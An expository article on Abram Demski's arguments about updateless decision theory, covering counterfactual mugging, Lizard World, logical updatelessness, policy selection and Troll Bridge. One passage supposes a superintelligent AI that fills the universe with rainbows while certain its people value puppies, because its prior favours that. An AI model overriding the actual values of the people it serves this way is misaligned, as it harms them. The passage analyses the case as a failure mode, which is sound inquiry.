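# Abram Demski on updatelessness and the conflict between learning and precommitment

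## Counterfactual mugging and the case for not updating

Updatelessness is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know everything that matters. An updateless agent chooses its whole plan of action using its initial beliefs and keeps to that plan whatever it observes. It therefore acts as if it had made every advance commitment it would have wanted to make. Abram Demski, who has written about updatelessness since at least 2017, finds it attractive but argues that it can stop an agent from learning what situation it is in.

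In the textbook account of rational choice, an agent begins with a prior, the probabilities it holds before it takes in any evidence. When it observes something, it updates by conditioning those probabilities on the observation, so the possibilities that the observation excludes no longer count. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. An agent that chooses this way at every step is "updateful". This causes no problems for most decisions, but it does when someone can predict the agent and acts on the prediction.

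### Before and after the toss

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gave what has become the standard example. Omega, a being who predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. On heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You first hear about all this when Omega tells you that the coin fell tails and asks for the money. You will never meet Omega again, so there is no reputation to build.

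A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Here the agent has a choice only when Omega asks for $100, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss | Expected value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. Someone considering the game before the toss wants to be a person who pays, but once the coin has landed tails, they want to keep the money. Only the probabilities have changed, from one half each to certainty of tails, while the deal and the person's preferences have stayed the same. Decision theorists call this reversal dynamic inconsistency. An agent can predict that it will later act against the plan it now thinks best, even though it will update correctly.

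Updating doesn't normally lower an agent's expected value. In an ordinary problem, what the agent does after an observation matters only in the worlds where it makes that observation. The expected value of a policy is then a sum of separate parts, one for each observation, so an agent that updates and maximises each part also maximises the sum. In counterfactual mugging the parts are not separate, because whether Omega pays the $10,000 on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. An agent that sees tails and disregards the heads branch therefore ignores part of the value of its choice.

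Precommitment, or binding oneself in advance, fixes the problem by changing the later choice. In Nesov's version, you sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and you don't pay. After tails, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so even a fully updateful agent pays. Signing the contract before the toss is worth $4,950 in expectation, so the earlier and later judgments agree. But Nesov designed the scenario to rule the contract out, since you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. According to the reference entry on counterfactual mugging at LessWrong, the online forum where Nesov posted the problem, people generally agree that anyone who can precommit should. They disagree about whether someone who hasn't precommitted should pay.

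### Choosing the policy by the prior

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) needs no contract, because it chooses as though the coin had not yet been tossed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit the theory to Wei Dai, who proposed it in 2009. They name the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies.

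Demski distinguishes two main versions in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An agent running UDT 1.0 that sees an observation *o* goes through its possible actions. For each action *a* it works out the expected utility of "my code outputs *a* on seeing *o*", using the prior, and it takes the best one. An agent running UDT 1.1 ranks whole policies by their expected utility under the prior, finds the best, and then does whatever that policy assigns to *o*. (A later version, UDT 2, also leaves it to the agent how long to think before it settles on a policy.)

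UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both pay Omega, but they can choose differently when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent will see either a red or a green light, with equal chances, and must choose to hunt stag or hare. Hare is always worth 3. Stag is worth 10 if the agent would choose stag under both lights, and nothing otherwise. If an agent running UDT 1.0 sees red and expects that it would have chosen hare on green, it gets nothing from stag and so picks hare. On green it may reason the same way. An agent running UDT 1.1 compares all four policies. Stag under both lights is worth 10, hare under both is worth 3, and either mixture is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent hunts stag.

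Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which not updating brings a real gain, not just a gain in imaginary branches. A researcher who can predict a trading agent from its source code has built a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The researcher will release it only when sure that the agent would then pay $100 million to have it switched off. Once the virus is out, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an action brings about, compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million and pays. Because it would pay, the researcher releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the threat. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that an agent that chooses among policies never has to do worse than an updating agent, because it can always choose the policy of behaving exactly as the updating agent would.

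That holds if "worse" means worse on average under the prior, so the prior determines which policy is better. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's stakes, the policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only while *p* is below about a third. An updateless agent whose prior puts *p* at one half will refuse Omega even after it sees Omega, because it still chooses by that prior.

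### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

The coin can be replaced by something that isn't random. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, another writer's account of a discussion with Demski, calls the problem counterlogical mugging when it uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead. In one common version, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi, where odd counts as heads and even as tails. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give each case a probability of one half, so the expected value is again $4,950.

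This is logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that follow from what one already knows but hasn't yet computed. A coin could have landed the other way, but if the digit is even, it is logically impossible for it to have been odd. The agent can find out which it is by thinking, with no new observation. Demski pointed out in 2019 that time to think can therefore hurt an agent that fully updates on its own conclusions. He also didn't believe that an agent should pay on every digit. Refusing on the first digit of pi seemed sensible to him, and on the fifth he thought one couldn't call either answer right or wrong without knowing the agent's prior.

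### Demski's case for paying, and Leong's reply

In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anyone should pay in the original problem. Demski replied that people think about decision theory partly to work out how they would like to make decisions later. He counted it against a way of deciding if it leads someone to want a commitment beforehand and then to want the opposite when the moment comes. Demski proposed judging a way of deciding by the expected value of adopting it, as estimated now by the person adopting it. On that test, being someone who pays has the higher expected value.

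He compared the reversal to a trip to the grocery store. It is sensible to plan to go, learn that the store has closed, and stay home. It would be odd to plan to go even if the store was closed, and then go home on learning that it was. Someone who wants to be a person who pays if the coin lands tails, but refuses when it does, is being odd in the same way, because the plan already accounted for tails.

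Demski expected defenders of the standard theories to answer that rationality requires refusing, and he thought that answer circular. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT), for example, judges an action by the value it would expect on learning that it had taken it. If the agent asks which choice will have the highest expected value in each future situation, judged from inside that situation, it endorses EDT because it already uses that standard, and any other theory could pass the same kind of test. Demski argued that if the agent instead asks which way of choosing has the highest expected value by its present estimate, it arrives at UDT. It won't switch back when Omega appears, because by then it judges by the new standard. Highly capable agents would rewrite themselves in this way if they had to, so anyone who wants to understand such agents should expect them to pay.

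The step from "judge by the present estimate" to "adopt UDT" is a bit quick. Soares and Fallenstein had already found that a CDT agent that rewrites itself does not become fully updateless. It commits to what looks best at the time of the rewrite, and it still does badly in problems set up earlier, for instance by someone who copied its original code. Demski granted something close to this in the same exchange. In his model, a CDT agent settles which muggings it will pay and which it will refuse at the moment it makes itself updateless.

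Leong's objection addressed that gap. He accepted committing to pay in future muggings, but asked about one already under way, where you made no commitment, know the coin fell tails, and gain nothing by paying. He thought it irrelevant that you would have committed had you known, because you didn't. He also thought it circular to argue that paying does better on average, since the average includes the heads branch, and whether that branch should still count is the point in dispute. In his higher-stakes version, where Omega wants to cut off your hand and would have saved your life on heads, a commitment you never made seems a weak reason to agree.

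Demski replied that the puzzle's description includes both branches. Nobody considering it now has seen a coin land, and an Omega who demanded $100 with no heads branch in the story would pose a different problem. That is a fair answer for a reader thinking about the case in advance, but it doesn't cover the person Leong described, who starts reasoning only after the coin has landed tails. Demski conceded more about that person than his general argument suggests. He said that an agent in a true one-off case hasn't had the chance to learn anything, so any behaviour is reasonable for it. He compared refusing a few muggings to making a few mistakes while learning, but said an agent shouldn't keep refusing for ever. He added that even a UDT agent will refuse if its prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails. The disagreement was therefore largely about how much an agent may know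 before its policy is fixed.

They agreed about updatelessness itself. Leong had come to accept it through a different thought experiment, a symmetric game called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which he and another forum member, cousin_it, had each thought of independently. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An updateless agent ends up with $9,900 either way, and an updateful one ends up with nothing. Leong liked the result because it needs few assumptions. The updateful agent does worse by its own accounting, in the branch it is actually in. This doesn't quite settle the original mugging, though, because there the person who pays on tails loses $100 and gets nothing back in that branch.

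Demski added a large caveat to his argument for paying, which had set aside "bounded rationality", the limits on what a real agent can compute. He warned readers not to dismiss this as a technicality, and said many parts of the argument break down once the agent is finite and part of the world it is reasoning about. He still thought paying was right, for roughly the reasons he had given, but he had become pessimistic about ideas like UDT.

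Demski's pessimism had been building for a while. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), he proposed a compromise in which the agent chooses its policy after only a little thinking, but he already doubted it would bring the insight he hoped for. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, published earlier in 2019 than the exchange with Leong, went further and described UDT as wrong in spirit and not just in its details. Searches turned up no 2019 post by Demski called "Thoughts on Updatelessness". He defended the idea again in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which opens with Omega returning every week to ask for more money because of a single coin toss.

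## How an agent that never updates can fail to learn

An updateless agent can still react to what it sees. Its policy assigns an action to every observation, so it can plan to carry an umbrella when it rains and to leave it at home when it doesn't. Demski's complaint is narrower than "UDT ignores evidence", and a sum makes it exact. Suppose the agent is considering a change to what it does on seeing some observation *o*. The change alters the policy's expected utility by

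P(*o*) × (average gain in worlds where it sees *o*) + P(not *o*) × (average gain in worlds where it doesn't).

An updateful agent that has seen *o* ignores everything after the plus sign, while a UDT agent always counts it at the weight it had in the prior. In most decisions the part after the plus sign is zero, so UDT picks the same action as an agent that updates. In counterfactual mugging it isn't zero, which is how UDT earns its $4,950.

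An agent using UDT can fail to learn when the stakes in worlds it has ruled out keep outweighing what it knows about the world it is in. More evidence can't help, because UDT never changes the weights it gives to possible worlds, so the agent may know which world it is in and still act as though it didn't. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, UDT works well in well-defined problems that have a high probability in the prior, but "in some senses, does not learn".

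### One coin, every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with what starts as an ordinary counterfactual mugging. A coin has landed tails, and the agent pays Omega $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and it turns out that Omega will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the tails case and paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the simulated agent paid. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and values every dollar equally, and he discounts later weeks so that the total stays finite.

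Leaving that discount aside, a policy of paying for *n* weeks is worth *n* × $4,950 under the prior. Every extra week adds value, so UDT pays for ever. After a hundred weeks the agent has handed over $10,000 and knows it will get nothing back. Demski suspects that many readers who were happy to pay in the first week will feel foolish by then. For readers who still don't feel foolish, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, so that the payments benefit a world that isn't logically possible.

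This appeal to intuition didn't persuade everyone. One commenter couldn't see how the scenario differed from a mugging in which Omega appears once and asks for a recurring payment. Another would pay every time if the bet was on a coin, but leaned towards never paying if it was on pi. The first commenter seems right, because the agent knew from the start that the coin had fallen tails and learns nothing more about it between the first visit and the hundredth. Anyone who thought the first payment sensible therefore has no new reason to stop. Demski admitted that the scenario conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and thought another example in the post, Lizard World, made the case better.

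### How the agent came to know the problem

Lizard World shows that decision theorists usually assume, without saying so, that an agent's prior matches the probabilities in the problem description. Even in counterfactual mugging, the analyst has to construct such a prior, giving heads and tails equal probability although Omega has already announced that the coin landed tails.

Demski asks how a real agent would get such a prior. More plausibly, the agent has been around for a while and has gathered enough evidence to be confident that it faces the problem described. It's less realistic that the agent came into existence with exactly the right beliefs moments before Omega arrived. Even with that evidence, UDT gives the expected answer only if no other possibility in the prior, including those the evidence has ruled out, has high enough stakes to change the answer.

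Demski made an earlier version of this point to Leong in 2019. He argued that placing an agent in a decision problem "from nothing" doesn't tell us much unless we can explain how the agent would become confident that it was in that situation. Someone builds agents or they evolve, and Demski saw no difference in principle between that earlier process and thinking ahead. This was why he could excuse a learner's first few refusals.

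Leong answered that an agent could understand a mugging without experiencing one, by watching other agents or listening to a witness it trusts. Demski agreed, but he expected such an agent to be generalising from similar situations, which he thought would work much like repeated experience. He argued this most strongly for logical uncertainty, where the agent is still learning how to reason, so nobody can insist that a rational agent would reach the right answer on its first attempt.

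In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski calls UDT's need for a prior "a real cost". He defines a decision problem as something into which one can put different decision procedures to see how well each does. UDT defines an optimal procedure for any single problem in which the agent's beliefs suitably match the actual probabilities. But it doesn't define one procedure that is optimal for all such problems, because the description of a problem doesn't give the agent a prior and UDT can't choose without one. EDT needs only the agent's beliefs and options at the time of choice, and CDT needs only those and some causal information. Demski thinks UDT's disadvantage is small if one's notion of an agent already includes a prior, as it often does in Bayesian models.

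### Lizard World

An agent that has to find out which world it is in needs a broad prior, because conditioning on evidence can't raise the true world's probability if it starts at zero. Demski's example is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate and more weight to worlds with shorter programs. This prior includes many very strange worlds.

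In one of Demski's examples, Lizard World, lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They look at an agent's whole policy, including what it would do on Earth, and reward it richly if it agrees with updateful decision theory. They make an exception for their own offer, which is itself a counterfactual mugging. Demski assumes the agent's prior gives equal probability to Lizard World and Earth. A UDT agent on Earth then refuses to pay Omega whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than the mugging.

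UDT can refuse to pay even if the lizard scenario is very improbable. For example, say that scenario has a probability of 0.001, and an Earth where Omega makes its usual offer has a probability of 0.999. The policy of paying is then worth 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945. The policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × *R*, where *R* is the lizards' reward, so UDT refuses if *R* exceeds about $4.95 million.

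Now suppose the agent makes observations that are a million times likelier on Earth than in Lizard World. An agent that updated on this evidence, while still treating the coin as undecided, would put the chance of Lizard World at about one in a billion. It would refuse Omega only for a reward of more than about $4.9 trillion. The UDT agent's threshold stays at $4.95 million whatever it observes. Unless there is a limit to how much anything can be worth to the agent, a large enough reward will always make up for a tiny prior probability.

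### Two envelopes, puppies and rainbows

Demski imagined people who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates and who build an AI that can work out which one is really theirs. If acting on the wrong prior, or on an equal mixture of the two, would be catastrophic, he argued, they would surely want the AI to update on what it finds. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that an agent has to update to cope with this kind of uncertainty.

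The commenter offered a simpler case. One envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. Opening one at random is worth −$4,950 on average. A plain UDT agent handles this correctly without any updating. If it has time for the computation, it runs it and opens the envelope with the $100, and otherwise it leaves both shut.

Demski's reply allowed for cases like this. He gave an example in which UDT does well and a variant in which it doesn't, and he used both again in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In the example, people are about to switch on a superintelligent AI. They know they value either puppies or rainbows, and they give each an even chance. Within three seconds, the AI will be able to tell which one they value. Filling the universe with rainbows scores 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies scores 90 if they value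 puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing scores zero.

| Policy | Expected score if values count only the actual world | Expected score if values count both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary values, UDT makes whatever people turn out to value, just as it opens the right envelope. The last column covers values that apply to other possible worlds as well as the actual one. Demski calls these "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to another researcher, Diffractor. If people value puppies in this way, a puppy the AI would have made in the rainbow world counts as much as a puppy here. Always making rainbows then scores 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, an average of 100. Making what people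 value scores 100 or 90, an average of 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even when it is certain that people value puppies.

This result requires people to be very nosy. If they count the other world at a fraction *k* of the actual one, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + *k*), which exceeds 95 only when *k* is above 0.9. But if they count both worlds fully, even a slight advantage for rainbows is enough. With puppies at 99 instead of 90, always making rainbows would still win, by 100 to 99.5.

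Demski argues that nosy values make sense, even though a utility function scores a world by what is in it, because one world can contain a great deal of information about another. People in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics already includes a specification of both. The Game of Life is a mathematical grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules, and anyone who cares about its patterns whether or not a computer ever runs them has nosy values. Beliefs can produce the same effect, as in Lizard World, where what happens depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Demski doesn't want to give all nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because he thinks human values may well be nosy.

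A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that if people care about both worlds equally, then making rainbows is the right answer, because rainbows take fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that "half puppies, half rainbows" describes what people prefer. But he had in mind people who have definite values and don't yet know what they are. For them, a universe of rainbows could be a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided.

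The commenter replied that this distinction fails for people with nosy values, who, whichever values they have, are just as happy to impose them on versions of themselves who don't share them. Demski still held that one should take an option known to be better by one's true values, even when one's own estimate of expected value favours another. But in an earlier draft, which he attached to his answer, he seemed to accept that the case for having the AI follow people's actual values assumes that those values aren't nosy, which is a large concession. The arithmetic shows that UDT can disregard conclusive evidence, but whether it is wrong to do so depends on whether one endorses the prior that leads to it.

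### Whether the strange worlds cancel out

Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that UDT with a broad prior will "probably not learn". One commenter thought this was too strong, because for every world that rewards refusing Omega there may be another that punishes refusing, and these worlds would affect the agent's behaviour consistently only if one side had more weight. Demski conceded that he had overstated his claim, though he didn't think that everything would cancel out. He now claimed that, unless someone designs the prior to avoid the problem, there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence UDT's actions more than its knowledge of its own world does.

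The lizard illustration supports the revised claim, at least when the rewards are large. Incentives from other worlds leave the decision about Omega unchanged only if their net expected value stays below about $4,945. If lizards offer $1 billion for refusing and anti-lizards offer $1 billion for paying, their prior probabilities must agree to within about five in a million. A prior might be that evenly balanced, but we would need a reason to expect it. If the imbalance favored the anti-lizards, the agent would pay Omega, which Demski thinks is correct, but it would do so because of the anti-lizards' reward.

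### A bad prior or a failure to learn

Another commenter asked why this problem was specific to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might start out convinced that God rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. A reasonable prior would give such gods a low probability, and the commenter thought that deciding what makes a prior reasonable was a question for philosophy and had little to do with learning. The commenter also had no objection to paying Omega every week.

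Demski accepted that the apple problem was real and that philosophical questions were very close to what he was discussing. But he thought UDT had a worse problem, because updateful agents can deal with the apple god in ways that don't help UDT against the lizards. An updateful agent can lower the probability of the apple god as evidence comes in, whereas for UDT only the prior probability counts. A preference for simple hypotheses penalises a god with a special interest in apples on Earth, but it penalises lizards less if they reward the same behaviour across many worlds. Demski added that if the agent's utilities have an upper limit, spreading the rewards across many worlds may also weaken the part that concerns Earth. People can also correct an updateful agent's estimates of how good its options are, but this feedback doesn't reduce the prior weight of Lizard World.

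This answers the objection that every Bayesian has the same problem, but not the suggestion that a well-chosen prior would solve it, which Demski doesn't really deny. In an imagined dialogue at the end of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a critic says that UDT gives up the best action in its own world only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that this is true only if one trusts the prior, and that "prior reason" isn't the same as "good reason". People who pose a decision problem stipulate that the prior is good. Nobody can do that for an agent in the real world, and people are still working out which prior they would endorse. So the critic is right that the fault lies in the prior, but an agent with a faulty prior would normally correct it by learning.

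### Yudkowsky's objection and Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about logical facts, argues more generally in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that every piece of information presents an agent with a trade-off. Learning the trillionth digit of pi might help the agent understand mathematics and so pursue its goals in situations it can't foresee. But once its actions depend on the digit, it no longer coordinates with the version of itself that would have found a different digit, so it loses out in a counterlogical mugging.

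If the agent knew exactly when the digit would be useful, it could have both benefits. Soto imagines an agent that expects to need the digit only if a quiz-show host asks for it. The agent could plan to calculate the digit on the show, give the answer and then forget it. But real agents rarely know which situations they will face or which facts will matter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent that avoids information. In his view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, and it never needs to stay ignorant unless someone is specifically punishing it for knowing something. He thought updatelessness is what keeps information from doing harm, because the agent still coordinates with its other possible selves after learning a fact.

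Soto accepted the definition, under which an updateless agent can decide in advance to let a later action depend on a later observation, and will do so whenever its prior favours that. He admitted that he had caricatured such agents as "scared" of information in a couple of places, and later wrote that he might have stressed the correct reading more. But he maintained that his argument had assumed it all along. The agent must still use its prior to decide which actions should depend on which facts, and Soto knows of no rule for this that works whatever the agent believes. An agent with a mistaken prior can commit to ignoring the facts that would have exposed the mistake. Agents with different priors can also adopt very different policies and so fail to coordinate. For both reasons, Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments.

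Yudkowsky's description fits the agent in Lizard World exactly. The agent sees that it is on Earth and reacts as its past self would have wanted, by refusing Omega. Yudkowsky's reply therefore rebuts the idea that updateless agents shun information, but it doesn't address Demski's worry that the past self may have known too little to be a good guide.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent has already lost the strategic advantage of not updating on them, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless. A reviewer of Demski's post held that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, since learning eventually means no longer considering worlds that didn't happen. The reviewer thought an agent should stay updateless about physical facts but learn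 about logical ones in the ordinary way.

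## Committing early when thinking itself changes beliefs

When Omega tosses a real coin, an updateless agent can compare paying with refusing for as long as it likes, because calculation can't reveal the result. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead, the agent may work out the digit while it is still comparing policies. It then assigns probability 1 to one case, and the other no longer counts in the expected-value calculation that favoured paying. Thinking longer is therefore a kind of updating, as Demski says in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, and a UDT agent isn't supposed to update.

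*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason to want the agent to ignore the digit anyway. In a variant it traces to Wei Dai, you can calculate the millionth digit of pi after you hear Omega's offer, but you must write your decision algorithm beforehand, while odd and even still look equally likely. You would probably write one that pays even when it has a proof that the digit went against you. Such an agent is logically updateless, meaning that it still chooses according to its earlier uncertainty about a mathematical fact after it has computed that fact.

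*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* points out that withholding the axioms of arithmetic from an agent doesn't make it logically updateless. A powerful universal inductor that starts out uncertain even about which mathematical theory applies still predicts distant digits of pi from earlier ones. This is because a short program generates all the digits, while a string that matches pi for a long stretch and then departs from it needs a longer program. To be logically updateless, the agent therefore has to disregard the results of computations, whatever axioms it knows.

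*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why disregarding a logical result is so much harder than disregarding a coin flip. In the simple models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent knows every logical truth from the start and learns only by observation. Its later selves will be no smarter than it is, so it can write out a full policy for them to follow blindly. If the agent still has mathematics to learn, its later selves will be smarter. It can't list what they should do for every result they might compute, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run and hand control to something it doesn't understand.

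### Choosing a policy after a little thought

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposes a compromise in which the agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy, and then thinks for much longer. The agent gets its beliefs from logical induction, which treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market that no trader with limited computing time can exploit.

Suppose the agent has time to run this market for *n* steps. It pauses at a much earlier step, *f*(*n*), where *f* is a slow-growing function such as the logarithm. If *n* is a million and the logarithm is to base 2, it pauses at about step 20. It then uses its current beliefs to choose a policy, a program that takes the market's final prices as input and outputs an action. The market runs on to step *n*, and the agent takes the action the program outputs. In an ordinary problem, the early beliefs might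 favour the program "take whichever action the final prices rate highest", which leaves nearly all the thinking for later. In counterlogical mugging, they favour "pay, whatever the final prices imply about the digit". An agent that ran the market to the end before choosing would know the digit and refuse to pay. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls this weakness "No Updatelessness for Computations".

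Policy selection also helps with Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In the variant, an updateful agent can work out what the predictor did, treat it as settled, and take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor has time to compute that choice and respond to it, so the best policy is to take one box.

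In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is a burden to the agent, but better than never existing. An agent that uses policy selection will plant them if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. If its starting axioms or sense data already imply that it exists, it is too late to make that commitment.

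Troll Bridge defeats the method however slowly *f* grows. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. The agent sometimes tries a random policy, so that it can correct mistaken beliefs about what works. If it crosses during one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. Crossing on purpose is plainly best, yet Demski sketches a proof that the agent will come to refuse:

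- Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing leads to 0. Its chosen policy will then be to stay put, so if it crosses, it must be experimenting. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to 0.
- The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the claim "crossing leads to 0" is provable, the claim is true.
- By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and stays put except when experimenting.

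A slower *f* only delays the moment when the agent finds this proof. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money tries to make the agent cross. Demski expected such a trader to lose its influence as soon as the proof appeared, but agreed that someone should check more thoroughly.

Christiano also asked how policy selection differs from UDT 2, which Wei Dai had described in a January 2011 email and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A UDT 2 agent chooses which program to become and how long to think first. Dai started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In his version, agent A has 10^100 steps of computation and agent B has vastly more, so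 B is likely to simulate A, learn what it will do, and defect. Dai thought A should become a program, K, that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. B then gains nothing by simulating A first, because A will defect unless B becomes K too.

Dai hadn't worked out a precise formulation, and he wasn't very happy with the idea when he reposted the email. Demski replied to Christiano that he knew of no problem that policy selection gets right and UDT 2 gets wrong, but he could define policy selection exactly. He also called policy selection "just a dirty trick". It offers no principle for choosing *f*, and the agent is stuck with the policy it chooses unless that policy happens to include looking for a better one.

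### Letting the agent choose its successor

A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because its choice can't change what is already in them. But if it learns of the problem before the predictor examines the agent, it will bind itself to take one box, because doing so causes the predictor to expect that choice and fill the box. Decision theorists call the resulting agent "son of CDT". More generally, "son of X" is whatever an agent using theory X would turn itself into.

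This looks like an easy way to get updateless behaviour, but there are two complaints. The first is that son of X is opaque. To know what it will do, you must first work out what X would turn into, and you probably understand the result much less well than you understand X. The second is that son of X is unmotivated. The philosophical arguments that attract people to X support X itself, and if there were equally good ones for its successor, people would have named it as a theory in its own right.

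Even so, son of X may be the same thing as logical updatelessness. Suppose the part of an agent that chooses its policy can do only a small amount of computing. It treats the result of any longer computation as a future observation, and chooses a rule for responding to each possible result. Such a rule amounts to a program, because one program can carry out the long computations and then apply the rule to their results. The limited agent is therefore choosing which program to run once it has more resources, which is what an agent does when it designs its successor. The limited agent could use any decision theory to make this choice, so there is a logically updateless version of CDT, another of EDT, and so on.

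Demski's policy selection comes close to this, since the agent can use its early beliefs to choose any program. He thought it wasn't quite the same, because in the cases people had studied, the agent chose a simple program that relied mostly on the later market.

One reply to the complaints is that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and anyone who doesn't trust X already has a problem. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding whether to build X, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand good reasoning, because trusting X's choice of successor doesn't explain why the successor is right.

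A more damaging objection is that, as Soares and Fallenstein found, a CDT agent that rewrites itself creates a successor that considers only possibilities in the future of the moment it was created. Suppose a predictor examines a CDT agent and fills the boxes on Monday, and the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. The successor will take both boxes in this game, though it will take one box in later games.

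### Ignoring the coin but not the mathematics

By 2019 Demski was leaning towards a third compromise. He still thought it worth being updateless about observations, but updatelessness about logic no longer seemed to make sense to him. Such an agent would pay Omega after seeing a coin land tails, but would refuse if the payment depended on a digit it had calculated. He was uncomfortable with this position because he suspected there was no clean division between the two kinds of uncertainty.

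This agent may lose little by refusing, according to an argument that came out of a discussion with Demski. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out whether the agent would have paid had the digit been even. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program and give it a false report of the toss. But an agent can check a report about pi for itself, so Omega must also tamper with the parts of the agent's thinking that calculate the digit. Those calculations are connected to the rest of mathematics, and nobody has a principled way to separate them.

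Suppose two agents both know how to calculate the digit. The first uses an obvious method, which Omega finds and alters, so the simulated copy of this agent believes that the digit is even and refuses to pay. The second uses obscure methods that Omega misses. Its simulated copy is told that the digit is even but still calculates that it is odd, concludes that it is in a simulation, and pays, since this costs no real money. Omega then rewards only the second agent, although both may know the same facts and be equally unwilling to give up real money over a digit they have calculated. On this view, counterlogical mugging rewards how an agent thinks instead of what it does, and failing it is not a serious fault.

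The argument works against an Omega that already knows the digit and has to pretend otherwise, but Omega doesn't need to know it. Suppose everybody starts with 10^5 steps of computation, too few to learn anything about whether the 10^10th digit of pi is odd or even, and later has 10^100 steps, which is enough. While still ignorant, Omega estimates the probability *p* that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability *p*. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1. An agent that Omega correctly expects to pay gets ½ × $10 − ½ × $1, or $4.50 on average, and one that Omega correctly expects to refuse gets nothing. Omega hasn't tampered with anything here, so refusing to be updateless about logic does cost the agent money.

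### When to stop thinking

To collect that $4.50, the agent has to commit to a policy after only a few computing steps. If it commits too early, it relies on poor beliefs. Logical induction doesn't help much, because its guarantees concern the long run and barely constrain beliefs after a short time. If the agent waits too long, it learns the digit, or what another player has done, and loses the advantage of committing early.

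Under policy selection, a sensible agent can choose the policy "think longer, then decide". But its early beliefs must be good enough for it to recognise how bad they are. Demski's ideal, which nobody had found by 2019, is an early state that already allows for everything later computation might reveal, so that a policy chosen then will respond well to whatever it reveals.

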